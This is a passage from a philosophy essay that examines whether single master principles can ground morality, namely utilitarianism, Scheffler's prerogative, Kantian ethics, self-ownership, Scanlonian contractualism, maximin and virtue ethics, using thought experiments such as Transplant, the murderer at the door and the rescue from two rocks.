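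Utilitarians can also say that these demands come from the state of the world rather than from their theory. If most rich people gave a modest amount, none of them would have to give very much. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues that any plausible morality is extremely demanding in the world as it is, and that we could realistically create a world in which utilitarian duties didn't seriously conflict with our own projects. She makes a similar point about a rival theory in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003). Hills (2010), in *Utilitarianism, contractualism and demandingness*, replies that utilitarianism is still the more demanding theory, because it gives us very strict duties to wild animals.

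Utilitarianism's demands depend on the facts, but so does every moral theory's advice, and theories can respond differently to the same facts. Knowing that the world is full of need doesn't tell us whether to give until one more gift would hurt us as much as it helped someone else. The demands might not end even if everyone gave. *The Demandingness Objection* accepts that utilitarianism could still require large sacrifices once we count future generations.

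### Permission to do less than the best

Scheffler's solution, which he called an agent-centred prerogative, was to let each of us give our own interests extra weight. He considered letting people do whatever they liked half the time instead, but rejected the idea because it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist.

Suppose you want to do act a, but act b would have a better outcome. Let G(a) and G(b) be the total good that each would produce, let S be what you would sacrifice by doing b instead, and let M be the multiplier that sets the limit. You may do a if, for every better act b:

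G(b) − G(a) ≤ M × S

For example, let M be 9, and suppose each gift you make does 100 units of good for others and hurts you more than the one before.

| Cost to you of the next gift | Net good lost if you keep the money | Most you may forgo | Must you give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 95 | 45 | Yes |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 450 | No |

Act utilitarianism would require all four gifts. Scheffler's rule lets you stop once your loss from a gift would reach a tenth of the good it does. The rule could also allow George to refuse the job, if the stakes are low enough, while requiring Jim to shoot, because nineteen lives outweigh his own feelings even when those feelings are given much greater weight.

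Scheffler didn't say what the multiplier M should be, and it is hard to find one that fits our judgements. If M is 9, you must still make every gift that leaves you 1 or 5 units worse off, which is far more than most people give. If M is 99, you can refuse even the first gift, but you can also leave a child in the pond when the rescue would leave you 1 unit worse off and do 100 units of good. The rule depends only on how much you would lose and how much good you would do, so it can't by itself make the rescue required and the gift optional when those figures are the same.

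Sobel also recounts an objection from Shelly Kagan. If I may give my own interests extra weight when I decide whether to help people, the rule seems to let me do the same when I decide whether to harm them. Suppose that killing a rich uncle would make him 50 units worse off and me 10 units better off. The outcome would be worse by 40 overall, but the rule multiplies the 10 units I would sacrifice by not killing him by 9. That gives 90, which is more than 40, so the rule allows the murder.

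The obvious repair is to add a constraint against harming people. Scheffler deliberately left such constraints out of his theory, because he thought nobody had satisfactorily explained why producing the best outcome should ever be wrong. His rule permits us to do less than the best but never forbids doing it. Margaret's doctors would therefore be free to amputate.

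## Respect for persons as the single principle: Kant and self-ownership

Margaret's doctors may not amputate her foot, because she has refused. Perhaps this is because all of morality comes down to respecting persons, a master principle that utilitarians missed. Kant developed this idea by asking what rational people could will or agree to. Libertarians, who want the state to do little more than protect people and their property, develop it by asking what each person owns, starting with their own body. Both versions explain very well why the surgeon may not cut up her healthy patient, but both face problems when respecting one person does enormous harm to others.

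### The universal law test

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that the supreme principle of morality is a command he called the categorical imperative. It is categorical because it binds us whatever we want. He gave several versions, which he thought were equivalent. The first, the formula of universal law, is to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, which specifies what they do, when, and for what purpose.

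Kant's example is a man who needs to borrow money. He knows he can't repay it, but he also knows that nobody will lend him any unless he firmly promises to repay it. The test has four steps.

1. State the maxim: "When I need money, I will get it by promising to repay it, though I know I can't."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone who needs money acts this way, as reliably as a law of nature.
3. Ask whether the maxim could still work there. It couldn't, because lenders would laugh at such promises, so the man may not make his.
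4. If a maxim gets past the third step, ask whether you could rationally will to live in that world. Kant thought a maxim of never helping anyone fails here, because everyone sometimes needs help.

If a maxim fails at the third step, a particular kind of act is forbidden, but if it fails at the fourth, we have only a general aim, such as helping others, and how much we must do is left open.

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, considers a man who gets money by making a false promise. She takes the problem to be that his method works only because most people don't use it, so he is making an exception of himself. This differs from the utilitarian reply that false promises undermine trust. One false promise won't destroy the practice of promising, and Kant didn't claim it would.

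Some harmless plans also work only because most people don't follow them. In an example from the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, someone plans to play tennis on Sunday mornings, when the courts are empty because the neighbours are at church. If everyone did this, the courts would be full. The maxim fails at the third step, as the false promise does, even though there is nothing wrong with playing tennis then.

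A Kantian can reply that the player's real maxim is to play whenever the courts are free. Everyone could adopt that maxim, since people would stay away when the courts were busy. But if we may redescribe maxims, a liar can do it too. His maxim could be to make a false promise when he needs £500, it is the 29th of February, and the lender is a retired dentist. Everyone could act on this without noticeably damaging trust in promises, so the maxim passes the test.

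The usual answer is that the date and the victim's profession aren't part of the man's reason for lying, since he would also cheat a plumber in March. That is true of nearly all real fraudsters, but someone could be superstitious enough to cheat only dentists on leap days, and his victims would lose their money just the same. Cheating the dentist is surely wrong because of what it does to the dentist. *Deontology* similarly questions whether, in Kant's original case, the fact that a maxim can't be universal is even relevant to why the act is wrong.

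### People as ends

Kant's formula of humanity applies more directly to the dentist. It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose one's aims by reason. He said that someone who lends money on a false promise of repayment "cannot possibly assent" to how the borrower treats him.

Korsgaard points out that this is a stronger claim than that the victim would object. Suppose you falsely promise to repay me next week, but I know you are lying and want you to have the money anyway. If I hand it over, I am giving you a present, and perhaps pretending to be fooled, because I can accept a false promise only if I don't know it is false. On her reading, people can assent to what we do only if they know what is going on and have some power to stop it, so deception and coercion are the basic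 ways of wronging them.

This explains the verdict about Transplant, where the surgeon can get the organs only by overpowering the young man. But in a case of Parfit's, you, your child and a stranger called Black are in a collapsing building. You can save your child only by using Black's body as a shield, without her consent, and this will crush one of her toes. Many people think you may do it, though you would owe Black a serious apology.

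If using someone by force always counts as treating her merely as a means, the formula of humanity forbids you to save your child's life that way, even when the only harm would be to the other person's toe. The formula then gives no weight to the difference between a toe and a child's life, just as act utilitarianism gave no separate weight to the young man's refusal.

We might stress the word "merely" and say that you don't treat Black merely as a means if you care about her and would have stopped had the injury been much worse. But a surgeon could also care about her healthy patient, and be willing to stop if his death would save only one person instead of five. We don't think that would make the operation permissible. Parfit also described a gangster who thinks of the woman selling him coffee as no more than a vending machine, and would rob her if it were worth the trouble. His attitude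 is terrible, but he pays for his coffee, so he does nothing wrong in buying it.

Parfit thought it more promising to ask what people could rationally consent to, and he later made this idea part of a theory that combined several others. Black could rationally agree to lose a toe to save a child. But to know whether she could rationally agree to lose a hand, we would have to compare her loss with the child's, and the formula of humanity provides no way to do that.

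Animals raise a different problem. As *Deontology* points out, Kant thought that only persons have moral claims on us, so a dog's suffering is not in itself a reason against the act that causes it. Kant still condemned cruelty to animals, because he thought it makes us more likely to be cruel to people. But if the last man on earth tortures the last dog, he has no other people left to mistreat, and the torture still seems wrong because of what it does to the dog.

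### The murderer at the door

In a 1797 reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant, Kant held that you may not lie even to a would-be murderer who asks whether your friend is at home, when your friend is hiding in your house. He added that if you say your friend is out, and he has in fact slipped out without your knowing, the murderer may meet him in the street and kill him, and you could then justly be blamed for his death. If you had told the truth as you knew it, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

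This argument about consequences is feeble, because the truth is far more likely than the lie to get the friend killed. Without that argument, Kant has only the claim that lying is wrong whatever happens. This is the sheriff case in reverse, since the householder who follows Kant gives full weight to honesty and none to his friend's life.

Ross thought it permissible to lie to the murderer because the good this does greatly outweighs the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he blamed Kant's mistake on the belief that we can infer with certainty whether an act is right from whether it falls under a universal rule. The same act is both a lie and a way of saving a life, and a rule about lies takes only the first description into account. A pluralist can say that the duty not to deceive is real but outweighed in this case.

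In a Kantian reply, Korsgaard argues that the formula of universal law permits you to lie to a murderer who questions you. He can hope for an honest answer only if he thinks you don't know he is a murderer. He would therefore believe you even if everyone always lied to murderers, so the lie would still work as a universal practice.

The formula of humanity, on the other hand, makes every lie wrong, because nobody can assent to being deceived. If Korsgaard is right, Kant was wrong to think the formulas equivalent. She suggests keeping both and using them at different levels. The formula of humanity describes how we should treat one another in ordinary life. We may depart from it when living up to it would make us "a tool of evil", but we may never depart from the formula of universal law. She thinks we should lie to the murderer, partly because we have a duty to help others and partly because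 self-respect requires us not to let him exploit our honesty. Kant himself had said in his lectures that my lie is "a weapon of defense" when silence won't protect me from wicked people.

This view is humane, but both levels have problems. *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010) objects that her argument covers only murderers who think you don't know about them. A Nazi officer who asks whether the man at your window is a Jew knows that you know he is talking to you as a Nazi. If everyone lied to such officers, they would stop believing the answers, so the lie fails the universal law test. Korsgaard had noticed this problem, and wrote in a footnote that if the murderer announces his intentions, you may only refuse to answer, unless he tries to force an answer out of you. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the formula of universal law forbids lying to the murderer even in her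 version.

The test also permits some lies it shouldn't. In another of Korsgaard's cases, a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who meet his criteria for a gift. You know what he is doing, and by lying you could get money meant for someone else. He doesn't know that you know, so the lie would work even if everyone told it. Korsgaard accepts that her argument can't show this lie to be impermissible, though she thinks you have no good reason to tell it and should tell him you know what he is doing.

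Her exception for evil also doesn't help when nobody has done evil. Suppose a woman is in intensive care after a car crash that killed her son. She asks whether he is alive. The doctor knows that the shock of hearing the truth tonight would probably kill her, and that if he says nothing she will guess. If doctors always lied in these circumstances, patients would know not to believe them, so this lie fails both of Kant's tests. Many people would still want the doctor to lie now and tell her the truth as soon as she is out of danger.

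Some recent Kantians defend Kant by arguing that readers have misunderstood his 1797 essay. *Kant and the right to lie* (2011) separates his ethics from his theory of right, which has its own principle and concerns the freedom people may claim from one another under law. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) also treats the essay as philosophy of law. On this account, Kant worried that a right to lie would undermine contracts, an argument that he borrowed from a 1750 pamphlet and that fails anyway. Other Kantians argue that the categorical imperative, properly understood, permits lying in rare emergencies.

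Reading the essay as philosophy of law makes it less embarrassing but doesn't solve the problem, because Kant also classed lying as a violation of a duty to oneself in his ethical writings. There he describes a servant who, on his master's orders, tells a visitor that the master isn't at home. The master sneaks out and commits a crime that the visitor, a watchman sent to arrest him, would have prevented. Kant thought the servant shared the blame. Kantians who permit the lie in the essay, which would save a life, have a more plausible view, but they need to explain why they don't also permit smaller lies whenever these would prevent smaller harms.

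### Owning oneself

Libertarians often argue that we may not take people's organs because each of us owns our own body as fully as anyone can own a thing. On this view, I wrong you if I interfere with what you own without your permission, even if doing so does a great deal of good.

Philosophers usually attribute this view to Nozick, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* notes that he hardly mentioned self-ownership in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He came closest when he wrote that earlier theorists thought of people as having property in themselves, meaning a right to decide what would become of themselves. He more often described rights as side constraints, which limit what we may do in pursuing any goal. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice*, reads the theory as covering only the duties that others may force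 us to perform, which are a small part of morality. Making self-ownership a master principle means going further than Nozick did and deriving all of morality from it.

Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, develops an objection about very small intrusions, which he credits to Railton. He imagines a pollutant that comes from driving cars, mowing lawns and making toasters, and only makes people's skin itch once a year. I own my skin, so you infringe my rights if your pollution lands on it without my permission. Nozick wrote that, in the tradition he belonged to, stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. If the size of the harm doesn't affect the strength of the right, justifying one itch takes as much social good as justifying the removal of my spare kidney. Millions of people itch, so nearly all industry and transport would have to stop.

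Tiny risks raise the same difficulty. A plane flying over your house has a minute chance of crashing into it, and you never agreed to that risk. A strict believer in self-ownership would shut down an economy to prevent harm as slight as an itch, which is the opposite of the utilitarian's willingness to break a promise for one extra unit of good. *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) argues that this difficulty isn't unique to libertarians. That seems right, since anyone who thinks we have strong rights over our bodies must explain whether car exhaust infringes them.

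Nozick saw the problem and proposed that we may sometimes cross people's boundaries without their consent, provided we compensate them fully. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off, in her own judgment, than if nobody had crossed the boundary. Suppose a factory's smoke makes ten million people itch, and each would think two pence a year fair payment. The factory may carry on if it pays them a total of £200,000 a year. The proposal also explains why you may push a stranger out of the path of a bus and owe him nothing, since he is glad you did it.

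Sobel admires this proposal but thinks it abandons self-ownership. A right that others may override by paying doesn't give you control over your body. It guarantees only that they won't leave you worse off, so the theory now depends on comparing people's well-being or preferences, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. Nozick was also uneasy about the proposal, and wrote that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means". He tried to limit it, complaining, for example, that if the factory pays only the lowest price people would accept, it keeps all the benefit of the exchange. Sobel answers that the factory could pay them more.

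Alternatively, we could say that rights are weaker when the intrusion is smaller. That gives sensible verdicts about the smoke, but then we have to weigh how badly an act affects one person against how much it helps others, which the appeal to ownership was meant to avoid.

### Rescue and slavery

If all duties come from ownership, you may walk past Singer's drowning child. The child owns her body but not yours, so you don't violate her rights by staying out of the water. Self-ownership therefore doesn't require even a small sacrifice to save a life, whereas act utilitarianism seemed to require too much of us.

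Nozick could agree that leaving the child to drown is wrong and deny only that anyone may force you to help. But then the duty to help must come from something besides ownership, so self-ownership isn't the master principle. Limiting the theory to when force is permissible also doesn't deal with every rescue. Vallentyne gives the example of taking your gun without your permission to stop a murderer from killing ten innocent people. This seems permissible, though the gun is yours and you haven't threatened anybody.

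Ownership normally includes the power to sell, so if I own myself, I may be able to sell myself. Suppose Leo, at twenty, sells himself for life to pay for his sister's medical treatment. At thirty he runs away. If the sale was valid, his buyer has the right to bring him back by force.

Layman, in *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, reports that Nozick accepted that people may sell themselves into slavery, but that Nozick said later in life he had never been convinced by this conclusion and couldn't see how to avoid it. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) instead treats his story about people selling shares in themselves as an allegory of how the state grows, and argues that slavery is incompatible with inviolable rights. This reading is hard to reconcile with Nozick's later remark.

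Layman suggests that the important part of owning yourself is being able to keep shaping your life, which would make even voluntary slavery wrong. But he thinks self-ownership is logically compatible with either permitting or forbidding it. We therefore need some other reason to choose between the two, and Leo's misery over the next forty years is an obvious candidate. The utilitarian doctors ignored Margaret's refusal for the sake of her welfare, whereas the buyer uses Leo's old consent to ignore both his welfare and his present refusal.

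### Killing one to prevent five killings

Suppose a gunman is about to murder five people, and Ada can stop him only by killing Colin, who is innocent. Most defenders of rights say she may not kill Colin. But if killing an innocent person is so terrible, why shouldn't she prevent five such killings by committing one? Philosophers call this the paradox of constraints. It arises for Kant's followers as much as for libertarians, since the gunman would also fail to treat five people as ends.

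One answer is that constraints, like special obligations, give each of us a different aim, and Ada's is not to kill anyone herself. This describes the constraint but doesn't explain it, and it can make Ada sound as though she cares mainly about her own innocence. It also gives the wrong answer if she planted bombs this morning that will kill five people, and can disarm them only by killing Colin now. If her aim were to kill as few people as possible, she should kill him. Yet killing him seems as wrong as it did for Thomson's surgeon to kill one person to save five patients she had made ill herself.

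*Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) starts from Scheffler's permission to do less than the best. It argues that if Colin needn't sacrifice himself for the five, others may not override his choice by sacrificing him. This is attractive because a permission to go on living is not worth much if anyone may kill you for using it. But permissions don't always protect us from interference. I may run for the last seat on the train, and you may still get there first. So we need to explain why others may not take Colin's life, even though you may take the seat.

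Nozick's answer, which Frances Kamm later developed, concerns what kind of beings we are. It seems to me the best available, or at least the hardest to replace.

If Ada may kill Colin to prevent five killings, then anyone may kill any of us whenever doing so would prevent enough other killings. If she may not, then each of us is inviolable. That includes the five, because killing them is impermissible even if the gunman does it. On this view, a constraint isn't meant to reduce the number of killings, so it is no objection that it sometimes fails to.

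If Ada spares Colin, five people die instead of one, and their high moral status does not save them. Kagan objects that if Ada were permitted to kill Colin, we would all be less inviolable but more "saveable", since morality would allow people to do more to rescue us. It isn't obvious that being inviolable matters more, and the five might well prefer to be saveable.

The principle also becomes harder to accept as the number of lives at stake grows. If killing Colin would prevent a million murders, his inviolability gives Ada the same reason to refuse. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether rights are absolute or whether we may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that, apart from this, he never explained why rights should always outweigh well-being. If preventing a million deaths can justify killing Colin, each of those deaths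 must count for something, and it is hard to see why five deaths should count for nothing, even if they aren't enough to justify killing him.

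## Agreement, the worst off, virtue and care as single principles

If Ada spares Colin, the gunman kills five people, and the only consolation they can take from the theory of inviolability is that he was wrong to do it. Perhaps we should look for principles that all six could accept. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon based a moral theory on this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Other philosophers have proposed that we should improve the position of the worst off, do what a virtuous person would do, or act from care for others.

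### What nobody could reasonably reject

Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In Rawls's version of the social contract, people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the people in Scanlon's version know their own circumstances, and consider others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them.

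To test an act, we compare the strongest objection any one person would have to living under a principle that permits it with the strongest objection any one person would have to a principle that forbids it. If the objection to permitting the act is stronger, the act is wrong. The objections have to be personal, so "it would hurt me" counts but "it would lower the total" doesn't. In the 1998 version, people also couldn't combine their objections.

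Scanlon's best-known case shows why he wanted this restriction. Equipment has fallen on Jones's hand in a television station's transmitter room. He is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Millions of people are watching a World Cup match that will last another hour.

Suppose that Jones would lose 1,000 units of well-being if we waited until the end, and that each viewer would lose a thousandth of a unit if we interrupted the broadcast. Once more than a million people are watching, act utilitarianism requires us to leave him there. A contractualist compares his objection with each viewer's separately, and missing fifteen minutes of football is trivial compared with an hour of agony, however many people miss it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people in a room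 both have toothache, nobody is suffering twice the pain. Similarly, no viewer suffers the combined disappointment of the whole audience.

Contractualists can also explain Ross's verdict about promises. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) considers a principle that would let us break a promise whenever somebody else would benefit more. Promises would then be worthless, and any of us could reject the principle because we all have strong reason to want to be able to rely on promises. But someone in desperate need could reject a principle that allowed no exceptions. Ross said only that we have to judge which duty is weightier, whereas Scanlon bases that judgement on the reasons people have for rejecting each principle. Neither can say exactly how serious the need must be to justify breaking a promise.

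### Five people on one rock

Comparing objections one by one leads to a problem in a case that the philosopher John Taurek made famous in 1977. The tide is rising around two rocks, with five swimmers on one and one on the other, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Nearly everyone thinks she should save the five. But each of the six has the same objection to being left to drown, and none of the five can add the other four deaths to their own complaint. The fairest principle then seems to be tossing a coin, which gives everyone an even chance but saves only three people on average.

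Scanlon's original answer was a tie-breaking argument. If there were one swimmer on each rock, their claims would balance. If one rock had a second swimmer and the lifeguard still tossed a coin, that swimmer could complain that she was treating the case as if he weren't there. To give his life any weight, she would have to let it break the tie.

Michael Otsuka objected that this isn't a personal complaint. The new arrival has exactly as much to lose as the swimmer on the other rock, and his claim prevails only when combined with his companion's. The tie-break also works only when the stakes are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Derek Parfit's in which we can either help Blue a great deal or help Blue and a million other people a little.

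| | Blue's age at death | Age at death of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 30 | 30 |
| Help only Blue | 70 | 30 |
| Help everyone | 35 | 35 |

If we help everyone, Blue misses out on 35 years of life. If we help only Blue, each of the other million people misses out on five. Blue has the strongest single objection, so the original theory requires us to help only her. Yet the others would then miss out on five million years in total, and Blue was no worse off than anyone else to begin with. In the transmitter room, ignoring the numbers prevented a trivial interest from outweighing Jones's. Here the million people have a serious interest, and the theory still doesn't take their number into account.

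Scanlon now accepts that both the tie-breaking argument and the ban on combining people's reasons were mistakes. His new argument still requires each objection to belong to one person, but lets that person consider everyone else's reasons. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other. W objects to a principle that would let the lifeguard save the three. The reasons that A, B and C have for wanting to live count against his objection. But if his objection succeeds, the lifeguard will also save X, Y and Z. Their reasons don't strengthen W's objection, but they balance those of A, B and C. This leaves nothing to outweigh W's own reason, so his objection succeeds.

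This gives the right answer about the rocks, but it makes the transmitter room case harder. If reasons can add up, a million viewers might outweigh Jones. Scanlon replies that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision. The television company owes its viewers an uninterrupted match, and perhaps they have paid for it. But Jones's agony cancels that obligation, so the viewers have no relevant reasons to add up. Routine maintenance doesn't cancel it, so the company should do that when few people are watching.

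That seems right about television companies. But Scanlon admits that whether an interest is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question", and that contractualism may not always provide the answer. When it doesn't, part of the verdict comes from outside the theory. He also knows of no satisfactory general account of how many small burdens outweigh a large one, and without one we can't use his new argument to decide what to do about Blue.

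### Does equality require counting?

Many philosophers think that equality alone settles the case of the rocks. Parfit argued that because each person counts for one, more people count for more. Taurek thought that equal concern for each person supported his view that the lifeguard may save either group. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality supports neither side, and explains why by comparing rescues to elections.

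Suppose we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each of them votes for their own rescue. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait win by two votes to one. The rule treats the voters as equals because swapping their names would never change the result, a property that Muñoz calls Anonymity. But a rule that requires unanimity has this property too. It gives everyone the same veto, so neither side can outvote the other. Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule, since it says we may save either side whenever their interests conflict.

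The tie-breaking argument assumes Responsiveness, a further property of majority rule, which means that one extra vote always breaks a tie. When the second swimmer complains that he makes no difference, he is right that the lifeguard isn't responding to his arrival, but she isn't treating him as less important than anyone else. If he had been alone on the other rock, his life would have blocked the majority in the same way.

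Frances Kamm has a different argument for saving the greater number. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob. Saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Al. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Al. Muñoz replies that Taurek can reject the second step and say that the two lives are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't interchangeable. Someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music might still be undecided if the law firm offered her another £100 a year. If the careers were exactly equal in value, the extra money would make law the better choice.

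Muñoz finds Taurek's view almost incredible, but suspects that no argument from premises both sides accept will refute it. Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, suggests that everyone in danger has a claim to a say in the decision, which would explain why the majority should win without combining people's interests. But Muñoz points out that Henning assumes Responsiveness rather than deriving it from impartiality. We can be confident that the lifeguard should save the five, but we can't derive that from equal respect alone.

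### Risks spread across many people

A careful driver hits and kills Bob, a pedestrian, through no fault of either. Bob's objection to a principle that permits driving is that it led to his death, and nobody has nearly as strong an objection to a ban on driving. In a large country, somebody will always be in Bob's position, so contractualists seem to have to ban driving, along with flying and most building work.

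One solution is to consider people's objections before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Johann Frick defends this view, and Rüger explains it with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 will save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10 units to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. For any one child, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so we would choose Vaccine 2 if we considered only that child's interests. We expect about a thousand children to die if we use Vaccine 2, but Frick thinks we can truthfully tell each child's parents that we did what was best for their child. If we instead compared objections after learning who had died, the parents of a dead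 child would have a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg, and we would have to choose Vaccine 1.

Frick's view seems right about the vaccines, but Rüger has a counterexample. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 made of thicker glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box or at the other 25. If he fires at the ordinary box, he will kill the person inside. If he fires at the others, the thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter, leaving those 25 hostages slightly but permanently disfigured and reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her, because death would be far worse for her than a slight disfigurement would be for any of the others.

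Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is in which. For each hostage, the expected values are:

- Fire at the 25 boxes: (1 × 10 + 25 × 9.5) ÷ 26 = 9.52
- Fire at the one box: (25 × 10 + 1 × 0) ÷ 26 = 9.62

On Frick's view, you should now let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box, because this gives every hostage the better prospect. The same person may be in that box, facing the same bullet, and only what we know has changed. Utilitarians would also let her die, because 25 losses of half a unit add up to more than one loss of 10.

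Frick could reply that all 26 hostages would beg you to choose the one box. That makes the verdict less shocking, but utilitarians have made the same argument about Transplant, that all six people would want the surgeon to kill the healthy one if none of them yet knew who that was.

Frick noticed an opposite problem. A miner is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of his 100 colleagues from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because he faces certain death and nobody else's risk would fall by more than two percentage points. But with a thousand colleagues, choosing the rescue would lead to about twenty more deaths, and Frick concedes that his theory then "goes too far". He would let another principle, about people's well-being in general, override it. Rüger complains that if contractualists can bring in another principle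 whenever theirs gives the wrong answer, we have no way to test the theory. This complaint is fair if they add the principle only to avoid awkward cases. But if the loss of twenty lives matters in itself, it also matters in cases where contractualism already gives the right answer.

Some contractualists try to combine the two ways of assessing risk. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harm people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with. A combined view may also better explain what we owe victims like Bob. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that if we consider only people's prospects beforehand, we can't explain why we owe them compensation when they are unlucky.

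### How much we would have to give

Contractualism may not be less demanding than utilitarianism, even though it lets people object to the burdens a principle would place on them, because the people who need help can object too. Scanlon accepted that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when we could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Ashford argues that his reasoning supports a much stricter principle, which would require us to give most of our income and much of our spare time. Someone who will otherwise die in agony has a stronger objection to our keeping the money than we have to giving it away.

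Ashford also thinks contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any world we could realistically create, while a plausible utilitarianism would become much less demanding. Utilitarians, unlike contractualists of Scanlon's original kind, can allow small benefits to many people to outweigh a serious harm to one.

Scanlon replies that we should consider what living under a principle would be like, not just the burden it would impose on one occasion. In another of Parfit's cases, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, White would have to give it up in turn once such a person appeared. White therefore has much less reason than it seemed to reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ. This reasoning doesn't apply to Singer's pond,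 because the rescued child wouldn't later have to give up the benefit of being rescued.

This is a good reply about organs, but famine relief is more like the pond, since nobody can ask a family to return food they have eaten. Scanlon also relies on the fact that each of us might need help as well as have to give it. But the very poor will hardly ever have to give, so they have little reason to want protection against demands for aid. Scanlon accepts that our duties to help may be "quite demanding", and thinks one strength of contractualism is that it explains why so many people suspect they should do more.

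Scanlon limits contractualism to what rational beings owe one another, which he takes to be only part of morality. He thinks animal suffering also gives us moral reasons, but that these don't depend on what anyone could reject, and he has no theory of them.

### Improving the position of the worst off

Maximin corrects utilitarianism's indifference to who gets what by putting the worst-off person first. If the options are 10 units each for Ann and Ben, or 19 for Ann and 2 for Ben, maximin requires the equal division. But it does this by giving no weight to anyone except the worst-off person.

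| | Worst-off person | Each of the other 999 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 50 | 49,960 |
| Policy 2 | 11 | 12 | 11,999 |

Maximin requires the second policy, under which one person gains a single unit and everyone else loses 38. Most people who care about the badly off would still choose the first.

The economist John Harsanyi thought the maximin rule was absurd even for choices within one person's life. Suppose you can have a dull job where you live or a wonderful one in a distant city that you would have to fly to. The worst result of accepting the better job is a fatal crash, so under maximin you should turn it down, however small the risk.

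Harsanyi (1975) makes a similar objection about morality in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought we should obviously treat the patient who would recover, but that Rawls's principle favours the one with cancer, who is much less fortunate.

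The example works only if the cancer patient has the lower lifetime total so far. If the two patients are the same age and have had equally good lives, whichever one we don't treat dies now with the same total, so maximin favours neither. But suppose years of illness have left the cancer patient with a total of 30, against 40 for the other, and treatment would raise these to 31 and 80 respectively. The lower total is then 31 if we treat the cancer patient and 30 if we treat the other, so maximin requires us to give up forty units to gain one.

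Rawls could answer that he intended maximin for a society's basic institutions, such as its system of property and taxation, and not for doctors. He applied it to resources like income and wealth, and even there he gave basic liberties priority over it. This defends Rawls, but it means that maximin isn't a master principle, and the doctor still needs some other way to decide. Harsanyi also thought it strange that basic moral principles should change with the number of people involved.

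The town's choice is about institutions, so the reply doesn't cover it. Rawls thought such lopsided choices were unlikely to arise in a competitive economy with fair opportunities. He may be right, but utilitarians also say that a surgeon who can keep her operation secret is an unlikely case. A master principle has to give the right answer in unlikely cases too.

Harsanyi thought that people choosing without knowing who they would be should maximise their expected well-being. With an even chance of being Ann or Ben, you would expect 10 units from the equal policy and 10.5 from the unequal one, so you would choose the unequal one, as a utilitarian would. Whether this thought experiment leads to utilitarianism or maximin therefore depends on how cautious we suppose people to be. A moderately cautious person would give the worst off extra weight but not absolute priority, which fits most people's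 judgements better than either theory. But we would then have to decide how much extra weight to give them, which we can't do using maximin.

### What a virtuous person would do

Utilitarians judge a visit to a sick friend by its results, so they have trouble explaining what is missing when someone visits only to do the most good. Virtue ethics starts with the character of a good person. Van Zyl's *What About Ought* discusses the usual formula, made famous by the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse: an act is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the same circumstances. A kind person visits a friend because she wants to see him, and a loving father doesn't leave his feverish daughter to do slightly more good elsewhere.

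To apply the formula that we should do what a virtuous person would do, we need to know what virtuous people are like. Hursthouse described them as having traits such as honesty, justice and kindness, and noted that each virtue gives us a rule, such as "do what is honest". The resulting list of rules looks a lot like Ross's list of duties, and the rules can conflict. Honesty and kindness conflict, for example, when a mother in intensive care asks her doctor whether her son is alive. Hursthouse could say that he should do whatever a virtuous doctor would do, but that doesn't settle whether he should lie.

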